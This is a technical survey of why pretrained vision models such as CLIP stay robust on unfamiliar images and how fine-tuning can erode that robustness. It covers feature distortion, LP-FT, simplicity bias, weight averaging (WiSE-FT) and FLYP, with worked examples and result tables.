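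Surprisingly, adding sketches of the first set of classes made the model no better at recognising sketches of the second, and slightly worse when the other styles were present. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut. Every sketch in those training sets belongs to the first set of classes, so sketch style is a spurious feature that predicts one of those classes. This prediction is always wrong at test time because the test sketches all belong to the second set.

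To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with photographs alone and 9 with the other styles. The shortcut may still have been there, because the new sketches also came from a limited set of classes, but the model couldn't choose those classes, so the shortcut could no longer cause wrong answers. The gain therefore shows how much the overlap lowers accuracy. It may overstate how well CLIP would do in ordinary use, where the overlapping classes remain possible answers.

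Generalization clearly failed for quickdraw. Even with all the other styles in training, a model correctly classified 50.7% of quickdraw images from classes it had trained on in that style, but only 1.7% from the other classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style, which might have encouraged the network to represent quickdraw images separately. Neutral captions brought the final representations of quickdraw images closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the held-out classes was still only 0.7%.

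Kempf and colleagues then looked at the earlier layers. For each class and style, they identified a *circuit*, made up of the neurons with the most influence on the prediction and the strongest connections between them. Quickdraw circuits were less similar to those for other styles (a similarity score of 0.218) than the other styles' circuits were to each other (0.268), and the intermediate representations also differed more. They infer that the network had learned a largely separate procedure for quickdraw. Such a procedure can work for the classes it was trained on, but it can't use what the network learned about the remaining classes from photographs and paintings.

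In the models that did generalise, the final representations of different styles shared more features. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is correlational, because Kempf and colleagues didn't force a network to share its circuits and then test whether quickdraw improved. Making the styles look alike in the representation is evidently not enough. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning. A standard method that removes style information from the whole image network left CLIP less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did, which the paper attributes to the network forgetting features from pretraining.

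Kempf and colleagues reinterpret the 2023 pruning experiment. In their reading, the pruned dataset had many other styles and plenty of sketches, so it resembled their most favourable conditions, in which the model only has to combine a known style with a known class. They also found that supervised classifiers became more robust when trained on more varied styles, as Fang and colleagues would predict, but that CLIP remained more robust. They suggest that richer captions may explain the difference, although the pictures they added in the five styles had only template captions. All their training sets were small, with roughly 0.5 million to 10 million images.

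### Familiar styles and broken correlations

Diverse pretraining data could make CLIP robust by breaking spurious correlations or by making the test images familiar. Drawings can do both. A line drawing of an elephant has none of the texture of elephant skin, so adding drawings to the training set gives the learner examples in which shape predicts the class and texture doesn't. Similarly, pictures of waterbirds on land weaken the correlation between the type of bird and the background. If drawings helped only by breaking the correlation between texture and class, training on drawings in one style should help about as much with another style as with the same style.

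Adding sketches of all the classes and images in the four other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 44.3%, a gain of 24.8 points. The other styles alone gave 10.6 points, or about two-fifths of the gain. Adding sketches of unrelated classes brought the gain to 17.4 points, or about seven-tenths, and the rest came only with sketches of the tested classes. At most about two-fifths of the gain can therefore be due to the model learning something general, such as relying less on texture, that carries over to a style it has never trained on. The true share may be lower, because clip art and paintings have more in common with sketches than the lack of realistic texture. For quickdraw, the share is close to zero.

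Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions seems to depend on having trained on similar styles. The advantage doesn't require copies of the test images, and it is still useful for classifying drawings. But it gives little reason to expect the same robustness in a style that is rare on the web.

On the photograph test sets ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions can't be the cause there. Near-duplicates can't explain it either, since removing the 266,025 closest matches to ObjectNet from the training data lowered accuracy on ObjectNet only from 44.0% to 43.7%. LAION might still contain many photographs with the odd angles and cluttered rooms that make ObjectNet difficult. Testing this would require removing all such photographs, which is hard because,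 according to the 2023 study, nobody has a clear definition of the domain that a set like ImageNet-A represents.

The best evidence that pretraining can help even when the test images are unfamiliar comes from iWildCam. Networks pretrained only on pictures of objects had never trained on wildlife-camera images before fine-tuning. They had probably seen few animals either, since only about 1% of a sample of ImageNet images relabelled by experts contained both an animal and an object. After fine-tuning, these networks did as well at new camera locations, relative to their accuracy at the old ones, as networks pretrained on animals. Pretraining must have taught them something more general than knowledge of the test domain, though the experiment doesn't show whether they relied less on the scenery at particular cameras.

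## How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

The benefit of pretraining persisted after fine-tuning on iWildCam, but fine-tuning can also remove much of it. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning often makes a network more accurate than linear probing does on images like the training data, but less accurate on unfamiliar images. They attribute the lower accuracy to *feature distortion*, in which fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but leaves those of other inputs largely unchanged, so the same last layer no longer fits both.

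### A network with two inputs

Suppose that an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct output is their sum. Pretraining has already supplied the sum as a feature, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. The network's output is

*v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

where *v* is the last-layer weight and *b*₁ and *b*₂ both start at 1. In the task's training data, only *x*₁ varies and *x*₂ is always 0.

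Linear probing keeps *b*₁ and *b*₂ at 1 and finds *v* = 1, the only value that fits the data. The network's output is then correct for every input, including those where *x*₂ is not 0.

Fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together. It never changes *b*₂, because the gradient for *b*₂ contains the factor *x*₂. With squared loss and very small steps, and with time in suitable units,

d*v*/d*t* = *b*₁(1 − *vb*₁)

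d*b*₁/d*t* = *v*(1 − *vb*₁)

Multiplying the first rate by *v* gives the same result as multiplying the second by *b*₁, so *v*² − *b*₁² stays constant. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 1. Together these two conditions determine where *v* ends up:

| Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Output for *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 | Output for *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
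| 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1.817 |
| −2 | −1.817 | −0.550 | 1 | −1.817 |
| 1 (from the probe) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both of the last two columns. All four networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the one that starts from the probe's weight gives the correct output for *x*₂. When *v* starts at 0, fine-tuning produces part of the required output by raising *b*₁, so *v* stops short of 1. Early stopping wouldn't help, because *v* never reaches 1 during training.

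This example has no spurious feature. The training data contain nothing misleading about *x*₂, because *x*₂ is constant in them. In the terms of Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, the fine-tuned network extrapolates poorly but has not learned a bias.

### The general result

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for a network that computes *v*ᵀ*Bx*. The matrix *B* turns *d* input numbers into *k* features, and *v* combines the features into one output. They have in mind something like 10,000 inputs, 100 features and training examples that span 5,000 dimensions. The theorem assumes that the pretrained matrix *B*₀ is within a distance ε of an ideal one, that unfamiliar inputs include directions missing from the training data, and that the last layer starts at zero or at random. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

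√*L*_out ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √*k*) · min(φ, φ²/‖*w*\*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*\*‖)² − ε ]

Here *L*_out is the average squared error on unfamiliar inputs, and σ_min is the average squared size of those inputs in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and *w*\* is the correct set of weights on the raw inputs. The quantity φ measures how far the starting last layer *v*₀ is from the ideal one, *v*\*:

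φ² = |(*v*₀ᵀ*v*\*)² − (*v*\*ᵀ*v*\*)²|

The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. Features don't change in the missing directions, so the network can get inputs in those directions right only if the last layer comes close to *v*\*. But a conserved quantity like *v*² − *b*₁² ties the last layer to the features, so moving the last layer that far also changes the features of the training inputs. The network therefore gets some inputs wrong whether or not the last layer comes close to *v*\*.

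As ε approaches zero, the probe's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When ε is large, the bound guarantees nothing. In distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct flaws in the features, which a probe can't do.

The bound also vanishes when φ is zero, which suggests training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all the weights, starting from the probe's last layer. This method is called *LP-FT*. Kumar and colleagues prove that it works when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case the probe alone is already perfect. The evidence for LP-FT with imperfect features therefore has to come from experiments.

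The assumption of good features is strong, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that it can hold when the pretraining data include both inputs like those used in fine-tuning and inputs unlike them. CLIP, for example, recognises drawings largely because it was trained on drawings. Some of what fine-tuning loses may therefore be knowledge of the test domain from pretraining.

### Ten unfamiliar test sets

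Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten test sets, using training sets of about 20,000 to more than a million images. They started from a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and from ResNet-50s pretrained in various ways for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar images.

| Task and unfamiliar test | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 (similar classes, another source) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
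| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (a near-replication) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of each class | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living17, new subtypes of each class | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMOW, North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, average of four unfamiliar sets | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
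| Average of all ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators tried to reproduce the original data. In distribution, average accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. LP-FT had the highest average in both settings, though on Entity-30 it trailed linear probing by less than the uncertainty in the figures.

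DomainNet isn't a clean example of the trade-off, because the fine-tuned network also did worse in distribution, with 84.5% on new sketches against 89.4% for the probe. The theory predicts that fine-tuning should do at least as well as probing in distribution. Leaving out DomainNet reduces the average advantage of probing on unfamiliar images from 6.9 points to about 5.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. They chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the unfamiliar images, which nobody could do in practice, and fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing. Overfitting late in training therefore does not explain the gap. On Living17, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. With LP-FT, the average distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009.

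These measurements clearly show that starting from a probe keeps the features close to where they were, but they are weaker evidence for the theory's central asymmetry. In the linear model, features in the missing directions don't move at all, but in the real network the unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far as the familiar ones. Distance alone can't show whether the two groups moved in compatible directions.

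### Robustness that rises and then fades

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned some networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, and others pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, on ImageNet.

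In both cases effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, although some remained on ObjectNet and on artistic renditions. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. While effective robustness fell, accuracy on the unfamiliar images was still rising, but by less than the usual line predicts from the gains on familiar images. Stopping at the peak would therefore give lower accuracy on both kinds of image.

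The line also explains why fine-tuning beat probing on CIFAR-10.1. Andreassen and colleagues fit it as

logit(new accuracy) = 0.8318 · logit(CIFAR-10 accuracy) − 0.4736

For Kumar and colleagues' two networks, this predicts 92.5% for the fine-tuned one, which scored 97.3% on CIFAR-10, and 82.3% for the probed one, which scored 91.8%. The actual figures were 92.3% and 82.7%, so neither network was noticeably more robust than expected. The fine-tuned network did better because it was the better CIFAR-10 classifier.

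Distortion can't be the only reason robustness fades. Andreassen and colleagues report that their findings did not depend on whether they trained the whole network or just the last layer, and training just the last layer leaves the features unchanged. The last layer may have learned patterns that hold only in the task's own data, as OpenAI suggested for CLIP.

Forgetting the pretraining task doesn't seem to be the cause either. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept it at 63% but didn't increase effective robustness. None of the other methods that Andreassen and colleagues tried, such as changing the order of easy and hard examples, combined high robustness with high final accuracy.

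Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets raised the peak, while an extra round of training on standard ImageNet before the final task lowered it by about one point. At its peak, the best JFT network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet test images that all the comparison models got wrong. Pretraining had changed which images were easy for the network, but by the end of fine-tuning its predictions were much more like those of ordinary models.

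### Simplicity bias as the other half

Trivedi and colleagues argue that distortion is only part of the explanation and that simplicity bias is the rest. Their DomainNet results show an even larger gap between probing and fine-tuning than those of Kumar and colleagues. Out of distribution, probing reached 80% and fine-tuning 45%. The fine-tuned network also scored only 76% on new sketches, against 89% for the probe, despite high accuracy on its training images. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts that worked only on those images.

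From CIFAR-10 to STL-10, however, fine-tuning did better, 90% to 82%, reversing the earlier result. Both groups had started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and tuned their training settings, so which method does better on this task evidently depends on details of the training. The networks also had to change most for CIFAR-10. On a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged representation, networks trained with LP-FT scored 0.79 on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on DomainNet and 0.99 on Living17.

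To measure simplicity bias directly, Trivedi and colleagues used Dominoes images, which pair a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, and each class has its own digit, which appears in 95%, 99% or 100% of that class's training images. At test time, they took the photographs from STL-10 and either kept each class's usual digit or chose digits at random.

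| Method | 95% in training: usual digit | 95% in training: random digit | 100% in training: usual digit | 100% in training: random digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.6% | 79.1% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.1% | 60.2% | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 97.9% | 84.2% | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| Training from random weights | 91.2% | 18.2% | 94.4% | 10.6% |

The photographs come from STL-10 in every column, so the drop in accuracy from the usual digit to a random one measures reliance on the digit separately from any difficulty with the new photographs. With random weights, the network relied almost entirely on the digit, and when digit and photograph were perfectly correlated in training, it did no better than guessing on images with random digits. A probe on the pretrained representation reached 77% under the same conditions, even though the digit and the photograph predicted the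 label equally well in its training data. ImageNet pretraining had made the photographed objects more available than the digits.

Fine-tuning started from the same representation and lost most of that preference. A linear model doesn't explain this. In the two-feature layer with a perfect correlation, if the strengths *a* and *b* change along with the last-layer weights, which start at zero, the core and spurious shares still grow in the ratio of the starting *a*² to the starting *b*², exactly as in linear probing. The extra reliance on the digit must come from something this model leaves out. One likely source is the earlier layers, which a probe can't modify and where a digit may be easier to pick up than a photographed object.

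LP-FT did best when 5% of the training images contradicted the digit, so some change to the features helped there. At 99% and 100%, it did slightly worse than the probe. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if the probe's last layer ignores the harder features, later fine-tuning may never produce gradients in the direction of those features.

They therefore modified the probe in three ways. The first applies the small changes to the representation that most alter the probe's predictions, and penalises the probe when its predictions change. The second uses the changes that make the probe least certain. The third averages the weights of several sparse probes. On the Dominoes images, starting fine-tuning from a modified probe raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT.

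The modifications helped less on ordinary photographs. Out-of-distribution accuracy barely changed on Living17 and DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the two unfamiliar test sets rose from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, compared with 87.5% for plain fine-tuning. The features changed about as much as in ordinary LP-FT, so Trivedi and colleagues infer that the gains didn't come from reducing distortion. They didn't measure which features the networks used on these datasets, so the evidence for the part of the account about simplicity is much stronger on the constructed images.

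### Why starting from the probe helps, and when it doesn't

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to larger networks by treating the kernel as fixed. Early in fine-tuning, the change in an input's features is proportional to the last-layer weights and to the remaining errors. A good probe makes the errors small, as Kumar and colleagues had argued. But it also makes the weights large, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. The effect of feature changes on the outputs grows with the square of those weights, so the network can correct its remaining errors with small changes to its features.

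Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa on 13 text classification datasets. On one of these, probing raised the overall size of the last-layer weights from about 1 to 25, while ordinary fine-tuning left it near 1. Scaling the weights up before fine-tuning made the features change less. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) did better than fine-tuning alone both in and out of distribution, but the large weights made the model overconfident. On another dataset, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data cut the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato note that their theory covers only one pass of training with a fixed kernel.

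Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a task that needs one feature that pretraining didn't supply. A linear probe gives the existing features the wrong weights because it uses them to make up for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT, which trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, "only delays" distortion.

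In their simulation, a network that already had 20 features had to learn another from 4,000 examples. LP-FT did well at first but then got worse, and it ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Training the last layer much faster than the earlier layer almost eliminated the distortion and gave better final results, though it took longer. Likewise, in the two-input example, *v* ends at 0.995 instead of 0.786 if it learns 100 times as fast as *b*₁. Their proof requires many more input dimensions than features and assumes that the features are at right angles. It also concerns new examples from the same distribution, so it doesn't show how often LP-FT fails on unfamiliar data.

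Choices made before pretraining may affect how much fine-tuning reuses pretrained features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network in which each feature has its own pair of weights, one in each layer. Fine-tuning effectively penalises the use of each feature, and the penalty is smaller for features that the network used heavily in pretraining. The relative size of the two layers' initial weights doesn't affect what this network learns in pretraining, but it affects the penalties in fine-tuning. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse old features and refine them. If the new last layer starts with very large weights of equal size, the penalties become nearly equal and the pretrained features lose their advantage. Large last-layer weights may therefore help only when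 they already favour the useful features, as they do after probing.

### When fine-tuning should beat probing

Fine-tuning should do better than probing when the pretrained features are poor for the task or when the shift is small. If the correct output in the two-input example is changed to 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ while the pretrained feature stays *x*₁ + *x*₂, the probe finds *v* = 1.5 and outputs 1.5 for *x*₂ = 1, where the correct answer is 1. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 outputs 1.04, because most of the correction goes into *b*₁, the weight that was wrong. LP-FT stays at 1.5, since the probe leaves no training error to reduce.

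However, fine-tuning doesn't always beat probing when the features are poor. If the correct output is 0.5*x*₁ + *x*₂, probing gives 0.5 for *x*₂ = 1 and fine-tuning gives 0.455. The flaw in the feature and the distortion from fine-tuning cancel in the earlier example but add up in this one. ε weakens the bound in the theorem because such cancellation is possible.

To test the effect of feature quality, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living17 experiment with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. This time, fine-tuning was more accurate than probing out of distribution, at 71% to 66%. In-distribution results alone aren't enough to predict when this will happen. On FMOW, fine-tuning was more than 7 points better than probing on images from North America, which suggests that the features needed improvement, but it was almost 5 points worse on images from Africa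 and Europe.

Probing does badly on several tasks in recent tests. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it had the lowest validation AUC of the strategies compared, 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Probing scores were also low in *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests models on recognising critical infrastructure in satellite images, and fine-tuning improved on them. With only 30% of the training data, the best model was a fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. Low probe scores don't necessarily mean that the network lacks the right features, though. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that when the task's images differ from the pretraining data, probing works better on the intermediate layers of vision transformers than on the final ones.

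*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures the drop from familiar to unfamiliar images, which these scores don't, and its results contradict the earlier pattern. Averaged over six training domains, probing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The other methods were close to full fine-tuning. Probing therefore doesn't always have an advantage, even under large changes of style.

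Full fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to distortion. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapted three sizes of DINOv3 to find manipulated regions in images, using 5,123 training images. Full fine-tuning was unstable on the two smaller networks, which had average F1 scores (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.221 and 0.110. The largest reached 0.681, compared with 0.774 for LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. LoRA's higher score fits the idea that preserving pretrained features helps when data are scarce, but unstable training would explain the smaller networks' low scores even without distortion.

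## Fine-tuning methods that keep pretrained robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning can make CLIP less accurate on unfamiliar images. Training a linear probe first (LP-FT) prevents some of this drop. Other methods average the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, keep using the pretraining loss, or limit how the weights can change.

### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, starting from its zero-shot last layer, and then averaged the result with the original network. Their method, *WiSE-FT*, uses the weights

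θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ contains the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals. The table gives its accuracy for a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five unfamiliar sets | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
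|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 57.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 54.1% | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 53.9% | 57.3% | 52.2% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 36.7% |

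At α = 0.5, the averaged network beats both original networks on every test set, including ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when nothing is known about the new conditions. Tuning α on ImageNet alone would give a value between 0.65 and 0.75, which lowers average accuracy on the unfamiliar test sets by 2 to 4 points.

The gain sometimes comes with lower accuracy on ImageNet. For ALIGN, a similar image-text model, α = 0.5 raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar sets from 75.0% to 78.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%.

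Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to the training settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on the unfamiliar sets differed by as much as 8 points, so ImageNet accuracy can't be used to pick the better one. Wortsman and colleagues found no learning rate, training length or other standard setting that beat the best trade-off from changing α.

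### Why averaging weights can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. In the earlier two-input example, one network ended with *v* = 1.817 and *b*₁ = 0.550, and another with *v* = −1.817 and *b*₁ = −0.550. Both fit the training data perfectly, but their average has *v* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input. Averaging two large networks trained from different random weights fails in the same way.

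Fine-tuning usually stays close to the pretrained weights. Suppose that *v* and *b*₁ both start at 1 and the correct output is 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂. Fine-tuning on data where only *x*₁ varies moves both weights to 1.225. For *x*₁ = 1, a network with weights halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned values outputs 1.237, almost the same as the average of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks' outputs, 1.25. If the weights are instead a fraction α of the way to their fine-tuned values, and the outputs are averaged in the same proportion, the difference is α(1 − α)Δ*v*Δ*b*₁, where Δ*v* and Δ*b*₁ are the changes that fine-tuning makes. This product is very small when both changes are small.

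*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a case where this condition may fail. For networks fine-tuned with the paper's method, a mid-range α was no longer close to the best, perhaps because the weights had moved too far from the pretrained ones.

*Model soups* (2022) averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks instead of choosing the one with the best validation accuracy. The networks start from the same pretrained weights and differ in their training settings. Like WiSE-FT, this method produces a single network, but it pulls that network back towards the pretrained weights less directly.

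### Averaging different spurious features

The closeness of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks explains why averaging them does little harm, but not why the averaged network performs better than both. In the two-input example, the averaged network's output only falls between the other two. For *x*₂ = 1, where the correct output is 1, the pretrained network outputs 1, the fine-tuned network outputs 1.225, and the network halfway between them outputs 1.112.

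Part of the improvement may come from the two networks failing on different images, so that each can correct the other. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT also correctly classified many images that both networks had got wrong. Some of these corrections could be luck, since averaging disturbs the network slightly. The images that both networks got right but the average got wrong give an estimate of that effect. They made up only about 0.5% of each test set, much less than the share that averaging corrected.

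Lin and colleagues explain the rescued images with an example. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass:

| Network | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
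| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their mistakes point to different animals, so the average is right.

In the theoretical version, each network uses two core features and three spurious ones, and the networks share no features. On new images, each spurious feature loses its link to the label with probability *p*, independently of the others, and then points to one of three classes at random. A single network fails when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, and sometimes when two of them do. For *p* = 0.9, its accuracy is 86.5%. The combined network has four core features and six spurious ones, which is the same ratio, but its accuracy is 97.3% because five or six spurious features rarely point to the same wrong class.

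To test the principle, Lin and colleagues made images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, and the colour of each patch matched the digit perfectly in training. They trained networks from random weights and combined the networks' outputs instead of their weights. With *p* = 0.7, one network reached about 71% accuracy, two together reached 78.6%, and 16 reached 86.8%.

When all 32 patches in an image had the same colour, there was only one spurious feature, and combining more networks left accuracy at about 37%. A network that used only the colour would score 37% (0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37), so these networks apparently did not use the digits.

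If WiSE-FT works by restoring core features that fine-tuning has distorted, it should help even against a single strong spurious feature. Lin and colleagues' diversification explanation predicts a gain only when there are several spurious features that tend to fail in different ways. The Waterbirds background is a single feature that always indicates the wrong label in the two small groups, so their explanation gives no reason to expect better worst-group accuracy there. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaged networks may still fail in the worst case.

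The two explanations are compatible. In Lin and colleagues' model, averaging the weights makes a feature that both networks use count four times as much as an unshared one, while averaging the outputs makes it count only twice as much. If the networks share more of their core features than of their spurious ones, averaging the weights therefore favours the core features. The rescued images don't distinguish between the explanations either, because two networks that use different parts of the core evidence, such as a dog's ears and its legs, could also correct each other's mistakes. Activation maps suggest that the pretrained and fine-tuned networks use different features, but not that those features are spurious.

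Averaging works less well when one network is much more confident than the other. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned network had an average confidence above 70% but an accuracy of only 37%, so its mistakes count too much in the average. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with less certain labels and blended images, which reduce overconfidence, before averaging. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. Part of this gain could come from a better fine-tuned network, but scaling down the weights of the ordinarily fine-tuned network before averaging worked nearly as well.

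### Keeping the pretraining loss

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, fine-tuned CLIP with the same contrastive loss used to pretrain it. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and trains on the image-caption pairs. It updates both the image and text networks, which then classify images from the class names, as in zero-shot use.

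Goyal and colleagues compared methods that all start from CLIP ViT-B/16. One is a *distance penalty*, which adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss to keep the weights close to the pretrained ones. They tuned each method's learning rate and weight decay, and chose α, using only in-distribution data, which makes their comparison fairer than most.

| Method | ImageNet | Five unfamiliar sets | ImageNet, with weight averaging | Five unfamiliar sets, with weight averaging |
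|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.9% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| Distance penalty | 81.6% | 57.9% | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 58.7% on the unfamiliar sets, and only LP-FT and FLYP beat that without averaging. Averaging reduced FLYP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on these sets from 5.4 points to 1.9, which suggests that averaging and FLYP partly correct the same problem.

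On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, a larger CLIP model trained with FLYP and weight averaging had a macro F1 score of 46.0% at new camera locations, compared with 43.3% for a soup of more than 70 networks. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight. But the FLYP network used higher-resolution images, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

It is unclear why FLYP works. Replacing the contrastive loss with the ordinary classification loss, while still updating both networks, lowered iWildCam scores by 2 points in distribution and 0.6 out of distribution. Freezing the text network lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference.

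Goyal and colleagues also tried to correct an apparent flaw in the method. A batch often contains several images of the same class, and the loss then pushes each image away from captions that describe it correctly. Removing the loss terms that do this lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour detection task. They conclude that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, but leave the reason open. They didn't measure which features the networks used.

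### Limiting what can move

The distance penalty helped less than averaging did. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests too, no penalty strength matched the best trade-off that WiSE-FT offered.

A simple calculation suggests a reason. In a linear model with squared loss, suppose that moving the weights a distance *d* from their best value in some direction raises the loss by *hd*². With the penalty, the weights move *h*/(*h* + λ) of the way from their pretrained value to that best value. If λ = 1, they move 90% of the way where *h* = 9 but only 10% where *h* = 1/9. The penalty therefore mainly blocks changes that the network would learn slowly and allows fast ones, which often include shortcuts. WiSE-FT instead moves the weights by the same fraction α in every direction. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the gap in deep networks.

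*Low-rank adapters* such as LoRA limit the number of directions in which a layer can change. They freeze its weight matrix *W*₀ and use

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

where *A* reduces the layer's input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them to the size of the output. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, *r* = 8 leaves 12,288 numbers to train instead of 589,824. The restriction applies to the rank of the change and not to its size, so a large change in a single direction can still make a network rely on a spurious feature. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in the DINOv3 experiment on manipulated images, but that test measured accuracy with little training data, not which features the networks used.

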